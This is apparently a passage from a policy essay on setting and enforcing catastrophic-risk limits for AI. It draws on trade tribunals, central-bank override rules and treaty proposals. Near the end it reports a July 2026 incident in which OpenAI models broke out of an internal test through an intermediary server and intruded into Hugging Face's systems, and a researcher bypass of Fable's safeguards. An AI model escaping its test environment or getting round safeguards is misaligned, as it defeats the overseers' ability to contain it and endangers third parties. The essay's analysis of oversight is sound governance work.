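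Canada used these rules to challenge Australia's 1975 ban on uncooked salmon, which was meant to keep out fish diseases. The WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest tribunal, decided the case in *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998). It treated the level of protection as an objective and the ban as an instrument, much as Debelle and Fischer had separated goals from means four years earlier. Only the country may choose the objective. The country doesn't have to express it as a number, but must state it clearly enough for a tribunal to apply the rules. If the objective is too vague, a panel may infer the level of protection from the measure the country applies.

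Australia had described its approach as very conservative but not zero-risk, yet a complete ban on salmon implied that it would accept no risk at all. It was also admitting live ornamental fish and herring for bait, which posed at least as great a risk of disease. A panel that looked only at the salmon ban would have inferred a far stricter tolerance than one that looked only at the ornamental fish. This inconsistency counted against Australia, as did its failure to assess properly how likely the diseases were to arrive.

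Australia kept its right to decide how much risk to accept. It lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules. Canada challenged those too, and a panel upheld all but one provision, as Taylor recounts in an article on the case.

A similar consistency test could help with AI. If a government banned a foreign model as too dangerous but allowed a domestic one with the same abilities and safeguards, a tribunal could object without deciding how much risk is acceptable. But while an exporting country can use the trade agreement to challenge another country's excessive caution, no country can use it to challenge carelessness, which is the main worry with a model that could cause harm abroad.

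### Three proposals for AI

The most detailed AI proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains 15 draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would pause a model only if government AI safety institutes found its risk unacceptable. The third proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is an appeal to governments. According to the OECD, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed it.

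| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Red lines call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the states fix | A ban on superintelligence, and the first computing thresholds | A duty to pause models whose risk is unacceptable | The red lines, which they have yet to choose |
| What a technical body may change | Computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the limits of banned research | The computing threshold and how to calculate it | Left open |
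| By what vote | The body's head can act alone for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree | No voting rule | Left open |
| Who can reverse the change | The United States or China | Nobody named | Left open |

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would rather limit a model's capabilities directly, but use compute limits because nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training. They call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, but the treaty's articles don't specify an acceptable probability. Scher and colleagues also leave open how safe superintelligence would have to be before the ban ended, though they suggest conditions such as a multi-year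 record of solving alignment problems. The Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would in effect set the risk tolerance when it decided to lift the restrictions.

The rule on changing thresholds protects the public less well than it seems to, because either government could loosen the effective limit by refusing to agree to a correction. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement would resist pressure to relax its limits, because the Council can act only by consensus. But the computing power needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued despite the ban on research, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would after three years produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. The head of the technical body could prevent this by immediately lowering the threshold to about 4 × 10²², but after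 30 days either government could let the old threshold return by withholding its agreement.

The thresholds also depend on one another. The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 powerful Nvidia H100 chips from monitoring. Such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. If the technical body cut the prohibited level to 10²³ without shrinking the exempt cluster, someone could reach that level unobserved in about ten weeks.

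Other countries would have little influence. They could recommend amendments, but the Council could adopt its own without their votes. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. If it seemed to be building superintelligence after leaving, other parties could attack its data centres as a last resort. The arrangement is realistic because the United States and China may refuse any treaty that lets smaller states outvote them, but it would impose the risk tolerance of two governments on everyone else.

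Scholefield and colleagues give experts far more power, letting them choose both the goal and the means. The safety institutes would set and revise the computing threshold, and a developer would have to convince them that its model posed no unacceptable risk. They could ask the developer to show that the risk was below a quantified level, but the treaty would not set that level. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, states would have to pause the model.

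The institutes' independence would be limited in practice, because they are government bodies and each state would enforce the pause on its own territory. A government that disliked a finding could pressure its institute or fail to act. The proposal also has no rule for disagreements between institutes. If a model added a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year, an institute that accepted up to 1 in 1,000 would approve it, while one that accepted only 1 in 10,000 would not. Secrecy may prevent institutes from fully testing foreign models, so they would probably have to recognise one another's results. The more lenient institute's decision could then apply everywhere.

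Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals would start regulation at computing thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Under the proposal with the lowest threshold, the states themselves would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. That would keep the threshold under political control, but some researchers think such thresholds need revision every couple of months.

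The red lines call, launched on 22 September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that would prevent "universally unacceptable risks". According to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, it calls for an independent organisation to implement the agreement but does not specify the red lines. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatures. The organisers also avoided focusing the text on human extinction because they expected that to put off most heads of state. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of an agreement. Even a line that everyone supported, such as a ban on AI systems that escape human control, would need a standard of proof. If a test suggested a 2 percent chance that a model could escape, somebody would have to decide whether the model had crossed the line.

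### What the Paris summit and the UN panel can contribute

Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, civil society, the EU's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* records some agreement about method but gives no numerical threshold. Participants thought thresholds were useful only if someone could check whether a model had crossed them. They found it hard to translate a limit on risk into a limit on capabilities, and said developers did so in different ways.

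Some doubted that AI could have limits as precise as those used in aviation, because models change quickly, have many uses and have caused few recorded accidents. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI is too new for a limit, but it doesn't address AI's many uses, since a reactor has only one main use.

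Participants also acknowledged that setting a threshold involves a value judgement about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide this. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to take part in setting thresholds, but did not say who should decide if those groups disagreed. They also did not say what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

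The UN has created a scientific panel that could supply evidence for such decisions but has no power to make them. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote, instruct the panel to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and to issue one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The 40-member panel presents the report to a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The panel's co-chairs also update the General Assembly on its work and hear members' views up to twice a year.

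The panel could report that estimates of a particular risk range from one in 1,000 to one in a million. If the research existed, the panel could also publish a table like the one for carbon budgets, showing which safeguards correspond to which chance of catastrophe. But it cannot decide for governments what chance of catastrophe to accept, require a company to submit a model for testing, or block a release.

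Even this modest role has met resistance. The Inquirer reports that the American representative, Lovelace, said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also objected that the panel's members had not been chosen transparently. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said they had been chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review.

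### One shared limit or many national ones

When harm crosses borders, a government that considers only its own citizens will accept too much risk. Applied to the whole world, the FRONTIER Act's formula would let a model with benefits of $10 billion a year run a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing $100 trillion in damage. Suppose the developer's home country would receive 60 percent of the benefits but suffer only 5 percent of the damage. It would then accept a chance of up to

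(0.6 × $10 billion) ÷ (0.05 × $100 trillion) = 0.0012

or about 1 in 830. That is twelve times the global figure, even though the government has estimated the risk correctly and protected its own people's interests.

A careful country also gains little protection from its own rules if others are careless. If nine countries each allow a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and a tenth allows 1 in 100, the combined yearly risk is about 109 in 10,000. If the nine shut down their AI industries, that total would fall by only about 8 percent. Border controls, which Australia could use against diseased salmon, would not keep out a pandemic that began with another country's model. Scholefield and colleagues add that competition between states could lead all of them to neglect safety, and that checking compliance needs international cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is global.

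National limits make more sense for harm that stays within a country's borders. A country with few doctors might reasonably accept more mistakes from a medical chatbot than a country with many, and its neighbours would have little reason to object. Differences like this also matter for catastrophic risk, since people who lack good medical care may lose more from a delay in useful AI. If only rich countries chose a shared limit, they could ignore those people. The separate majorities in the ozone treaty offer some protection against this, while a Council of the United States and China would offer much less.

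A shared limit might also be too loose, because reluctant governments would bargain over it. The Montreal Protocol reduces this problem by letting any party adopt stricter controls than the treaty requires. For catastrophic AI risk, a common maximum that any party could tighten for itself seems better than separate national tolerances. The parties would also need to agree on the baseline and the burden of proof. Otherwise, each could report that it was within the limit while allowing a different amount of risk.

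Getting large states to accept such a maximum would be harder than it was for CFCs. Chemical companies developed profitable substitutes for CFCs, and the Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. A state that gave up a powerful AI model might have no equally good substitute, and might fear losing an economic or military advantage to a rival that refused to sign.

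## What happens when an expert body misses its target

Any law or treaty that limits AI risk has to settle what happens if the expert body lets the risk rise above the limit. Central banks miss their inflation targets fairly often, so governments have practice responding. A government can make the bank explain the miss, dismiss its governor, or use an *override*, a legal power that lets elected politicians set aside an expert body's decision or suspend its goal.

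### Letters to the Chancellor

If British inflation moves more than 1 percentage point away from the 2 percent target, in either direction, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the Chancellor, who replies. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the governor must cover five things:

- why inflation has moved away from the target, and where it is heading
- what the Monetary Policy Committee is doing about it
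- how long the committee thinks the return to target should take
- what trade-off it has made between inflation and output
- how its approach meets the government's objectives

The governor publishes the letter with the minutes of the committee's next meeting, which gives members time to agree on a strategy. If inflation is still more than a percentage point away from the target after three months, the governor must write again.

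The rule dates from 1997, but no governor had to write until April 2007, when inflation had reached 3.1 percent. Governors have since written dozens of letters, often several in a row, because a large miss usually lasts longer than three months.

In December 2025 the governor wrote to the Chancellor to explain why inflation was 3.2 percent (Bailey, 2025). He blamed food prices, labour costs, and charges such as vehicle tax and water bills, which accounted for about 0.4 points of the overshoot. He also mentioned a rise in employers' payroll contributions, which came from the Chancellor's own budget. The committee had just cut its interest rate to 3.75 percent and expected inflation to be close to 2 percent from April.

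Inflation was 3.3 percent in March 2026, and the war in Iran was raising energy costs. The Bank was now forecasting 3.1 percent for the spring and 3.3 percent for the summer. In a reply published on 30 April (HM Treasury, 2026), Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, wrote that the government "fully supports" the committee's independence and listed her own measures to hold down prices. She did not impose a penalty or ask for a change of policy.

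The letters put forecasts and excuses on the public record. Anyone can compare Bailey's December forecast with the April one and ask how much of the difference the war explains. The letters are less informative about the trade-off, which is the item closest to the goal. Bailey listed the factors the committee considers in deciding how fast to return to 2 percent, but he committed the committee only to "the medium term" and did not say how much output it was trying to protect.

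### Dismissal in New Zealand

New Zealand's 1989 act allowed the finance minister to have the central bank's governor removed if his performance in meeting the agreed targets was inadequate. Inflation rose slightly above the 2 percent ceiling in 1995 and 1996, even excluding the price changes that the bank's agreement excused. The bank's non-executive directors, who monitored the governor, reviewed both breaches and did not recommend dismissal. The governor, Don Brash, stayed until 2002, when he left to enter politics.

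Both misses would have fallen within the wider target range agreed in December 1996. The directors had asked whether Brash acted reasonably given what he knew, and had not treated the breach as proof of failure. That seems fair, since a governor cannot foresee every shock, but it means that even the strictest contract in central banking depended on the directors' judgement of his conduct.

### Overriding a central bank

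| | What the government may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Give the Bank directions on monetary policy | Only in "extreme economic circumstances". The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case |
| Canada | Give the governor a written directive | The minister must consult the governor, get cabinet approval, set a fixed period and publish the directive |
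| New Zealand (1989 act) | Replace price stability with another economic aim | A published order, for up to 12 months at a time |
| Australia | Decide the policy itself if it cannot agree with the bank | The treasurer must give Parliament the order and both sides' accounts of the dispute |

No government has used any of these powers. Canada's power came out of a dispute in 1961, when ministers and the central bank governor, James Coyne, each denied responsibility for tight money and Coyne eventually resigned. His successor wanted ministers to have a formal power to direct the bank, so that the public would know whom to blame. A governor who could not accept a directive would be expected to resign, so issuing one would be very embarrassing.

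Australia recently came close to giving up its government's power to override the central bank. An independent review recommended abolishing the power, arguing that it undermined the bank's credibility and that interest rates should be insulated from short-run politics, according to The Nightly's *Reserve Bank*. Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* records the arguments a Senate committee heard in February 2024. Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, pointed out that ministers held the power and had never used it, and that Parliament could always pass a law if it disagreed with the bank. He added that comparable countries had no such power, which seems inconsistent with the British and Canadian clauses.

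Ian Macfarlane, a former governor, wanted to keep the override. He warned that without it, a government in a crisis would rush through badly drafted legislation. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, thought abolishing the override could even make the bank less independent, because ministers without an open procedure might pressure board members in private.

InDaily's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reports that the government eventually backed down to win the Greens' votes. The final law, Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024), repealed only the first subsection of the old clause and left the override in place.

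### Why an unused override can still matter

The economist Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 how a government's power to overrule its central banker can improve policy even if it is never used. She started from Kenneth Rogoff's earlier proposal that a government appoint a "conservative" central banker, who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker keeps average inflation low but does too little to support output in a bad recession. Lohmann let the government overrule the banker, but with damaging consequences for the government, such as a public row or a loss of investors' trust. According to Debelle and Fischer's summary of her result, the government never overrules the banker, because the banker responds more strongly to large shocks to avoid being overruled.

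A simplified version shows why. Let d be the distance, in percentage points of output, between the policy the banker chooses and the one the government would choose. Suppose the government loses d² from that difference and would lose c by overruling the banker. It will overrule whenever d² is greater than c. If c is 4, the banker has to stay within 2 points of the government's choice to avoid being overruled.

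| Difference the banker would prefer | Override is free (c = 0) | Override costs 4 | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point, after a small shock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 points, after a large shock | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If the government can override the central banker without penalty, the banker obeys it, and the temptation to overstimulate the economy returns. With no override, the banker's priorities prevail even in a depression. A moderate penalty gives the government reason to leave the banker alone in ordinary times but still lets it protect the public in extreme ones. The Australian procedure comes fairly close to this arrangement, since a treasurer who used it would have to explain the dispute to Parliament and take the blame for the results.

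The model assumes that the government can see how far the banker's policy is from its own. This is roughly true for interest rates, because a treasurer has economists and forecasts to compare with the bank's. But a minister who wanted to overrule an AI regulator would have to know that the regulator was allowing a risk of one in 1,000 when the law permits one in 10,000, and nobody can measure that risk directly.

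### Paying the banker for low inflation

Carl Walsh's contract, described earlier, penalises a central banker in proportion to inflation. To see how large the penalty must be, suppose the country wants output k points higher than the economy normally produces, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point. With μ as the weight on output and t as the penalty for each point of inflation, average inflation above the ideal rate works out as

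average excess inflation = μk − t/2

If μ is 0.5 and k is 4, a banker without a contract produces 2 points of excess inflation on average, and a penalty of 4 removes it. The temptation to inflate is equally strong in good years and bad ones, so a constant penalty cancels it exactly.

Debelle and Fischer note that only the extra penalty for an extra point of inflation affects the banker's choices, so the government can raise the basic salary enough to make the job attractive. They also suggest that in practice the fine may be dismissal. Dismissal is a cruder incentive, because a governor loses the job whether inflation is slightly or far too high.

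### A catastrophe comes too late

These arrangements rely on frequent misses that do limited damage. If a catastrophe killed thousands of people, Parliament would certainly know that something had gone wrong, but the governor's letter would come too late to save the policy. Parliament would learn very little from a year without a catastrophe, since on the earlier figures even ten such years barely distinguish a careful regulator from a careless one.

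Penalties after the event have the same weakness. Imagine that the head of an AI regulator could let the yearly chance of a catastrophe rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and would gain something worth $50,000 a year by doing so, perhaps an easier life or a better chance of a job with a developer. A fine payable after a catastrophe would have to be at least

$50,000 ÷ (0.001 − 0.0001) ≈ $56 million

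to outweigh the gain. She could not pay it, and she would probably have left office before it fell due. The threat of dismissal is weaker still, since her carelessness would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to her yearly chance of losing the job.

Politicians also hear more complaints when a regulator is too strict than when it is too lax. Companies and customers object to strict rules within a week, while the people who might die in a future attack because of lax ones have no reason to write to their representatives. Politicians would therefore probably use an AI override more often to loosen the rules than to tighten them, unless something frightening had just happened.

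### Near misses

A legislature could respond to smaller events with causes similar to those of a catastrophe. Suppose that one in 100 serious near misses turns into a catastrophe, and that each regulator oversees 50 systems, as in the earlier example. Over two years, the careful regulator would expect one near miss and the careless one would expect ten. If Parliament required a public explanation after five near misses in two years, the careful regulator would have a 0.4 percent chance of having to give one, and the careless regulator a 97 percent chance. Parliament could therefore judge which kind of regulator it has much better from two years of near-miss records than from a decade without a catastrophe.

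Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to catastrophes for AI, and it may differ greatly between kinds of harm. A model that escapes from a test leaves traces, but someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack may leave none until the attack succeeds. A regulator whose head could be dismissed over the number of near misses would also have a reason to define them narrowly, and companies would have a reason not to report them. So it would be better to use the number to start an investigation than to punish anyone automatically.

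The events of July 2026 show some of the practical difficulties. OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts over a million AI models. According to Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*, an intermediary server meant to isolate the test gave the models a route to the internet. Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July and called the police, but did not know whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward on 21 July. A trigger that required someone to identify the model first would have lost those five days, so the clock should start when anyone detects the intrusion.

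Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Darden School of Business's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The second bill would require some developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene.

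Attention doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis, though. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. According to Cahoon and Sparacino, David Hoffman, a professor at Duke University, attributed the breach to a failure of governance, while others blamed a rogue AI. He called for outside oversight of such tests. A law that specified in advance who investigates a near miss, and what they must publish, would make the most exciting explanation less likely to prevail.

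### Forecast audits and scheduled reviews

An AI regulator could also write open letters when too many of its forecasts miss. Each year it would publish forecast ranges for 20 measurable outcomes, such as the number of serious AI-assisted intrusions or how long hired testers need to get past a model's safeguards. If it claims 80 percent confidence in each range, about 16 of the 20 results should fall inside. If the forecasts were sound and independent, 12 or fewer would fall inside only about 3 percent of the time, so 12 would be a sensible threshold for requiring a letter. The regulator would have to explain which assumptions had failed and recalculate its estimates of catastrophic risk to reflect those failures.

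This rule resembles the Bank's 1-point band, but a regulator could satisfy it by choosing easy questions or very wide ranges. Somebody else, perhaps a committee's staff, should therefore pick the questions and give narrower ranges better scores. The forecasts also would not be fully independent, because one surprising model could make many of them wrong at once.

Scheduled reviews can examine what no forecast covers. The Australian review was the first comprehensive review of the country's central bank in more than 30 years, and it proposed another every five years. Five years would span many generations of AI models, so a yearly review seems more suitable for AI, with an extra one whenever a regulator changes an important assumption. Reviewers should ask both whether the risk was low and why, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's rating.

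### Returning the decision to the legislature

Some events should end the regulator's authority to decide alone. A law could list them, such as when a model gains an ability that none of the harm scenarios covered, or when the regulator can no longer estimate a test's miss rate. The matter would then return to the legislature automatically, so a minister could not keep it off the agenda.

The default if the legislature does nothing matters more than the deadline. If approvals continue until members vote to stop them, inaction means accepting a risk nobody has assessed. But if they lapse until members vote to renew them, a busy or divided chamber could take a useful and probably safe model away from millions of people. A reasonable compromise would let existing uses continue under the strictest safeguards already available and bar new uses, with a vote due in, say, 60 days.

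Similarly, under the British override, a direction to the Bank lapses unless both Houses approve it. The technique is especially useful in the United States, where *Chadha* bars Congress from vetoing officials' orders. Congress can instead pass a statute under which emergency orders expire unless it extends them, so a president who wants a longer restriction has to win a vote.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

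The United States government used an emergency power over AI in June 2026 without publishing any target. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

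A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, triggered the order. Fable had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the order gave no specific details and that the company had received evidence only verbally. It argues that applying the same standard to every developer would stop essentially all new releases.

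Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic was thus measuring marginal risk, with those models already available as its baseline. The government may have used a different baseline, or feared what a better trick might unlock. Outsiders cannot tell, because it published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the department probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, which it had often used for chip sales to China but never so broadly.

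The conditions for lifting the order were equally unclear. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable returned to general use the next day. Nobody outside the government can say what level of risk it considered too high on 12 June or acceptable on 30 June.

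In the intervention's favor, officials acted within three days of the release, far faster than any legislature could have, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concedes that the intervention may have been legitimate. Transformer agrees that private companies should not decide what risks society bears, but objects that officials intervened without formal testing or an agreed threshold.

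In Lohmann's terms, the override was too easy. Officials did not have to publish anything, consult a legislature or defend the decision in advance, so they could credibly threaten to do it again. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release in July, according to Axios. The threat changed a company's behaviour without a second order, much as the model predicts. However, OpenAI had to guess the government's aim, which is known in the model.

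The president's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement and promised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Critics with quite different politics concluded that companies faced licensing anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress largely agreed in August. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, pointed out that the administration had still not released the framework. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

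Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), worried about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors". With a published threshold, people could have checked whether officials treated Anthropic's rivals the same way, just as the trade tribunal compared Australia's rules for salmon with its rules for ornamental fish.

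Conner, who also wrote the August article, wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Disclosure would have made the most difference in June. Even under the British rule, where an order lapses after 28 days without a vote, this one would have ended before Parliament had to vote.

### Overseers who can judge the work

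Every remedy described so far requires someone outside the expert body who can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that existing delegation depends on that ability. The paper is mainly about a hypothetical superintelligent authority, which would understand its overseers far better than they understood it. A parliamentary committee overseeing a regulator staffed by humans has a milder version of the same problem.

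The paper discusses one possible solution, which draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz holds that an authority can be legitimate even if people cannot understand its reasoning, as long as obeying it helps them do what they already have reason to do. They can judge whether it helps from its track record, as most people judge a surgeon. This works for inflation but not for catastrophes, because a regulator's record will look clean for years whatever it does. Overseers therefore have to judge the regulator's reasoning, which is much harder.

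Legislatures can hire some of the expertise they need to check a regulator's work. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment until it defunded the office in 1995. A similar office could repeat a sample of the regulator's tests and read the secret evidence. It could also pay a second team to argue that the regulator is wrong. Committee members who could not assess a biology test themselves could still notice if the regulator failed to answer a specific objection to it.

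Better-informed politicians may still misuse an override. In September 2024, with an election due within months, the Australian Greens offered to support the central bank reforms if the treasurer used his power to force an interest rate cut. He refused. But experts can also be wrong, and overruling them can be the responsible choice. Steven Hamilton, an economist who gave evidence to the Australian Senate, recalled that Treasurer Ted Theodore wanted to increase spending during the 1930s Depression. The head of the Commonwealth Bank, then Australia's central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and ministers could not overrule him.

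For AI, a government should face a stricter procedure when it overrides the expert body to loosen the rules than when it does so to tighten them, because loosening them by mistake could contribute to an irreversible disaster, while tightening them by mistake deprives people of a useful model for a few weeks. A minister could therefore be allowed to suspend a model immediately for a short period, with published reasons and a quick court hearing. Letting a model exceed the limit should normally require a recorded vote of the legislature. The remit's exception for declared emergencies, such as an epidemic, would remain, but a minister who used it would have to report the estimated extra risk and let the permission expire within weeks.
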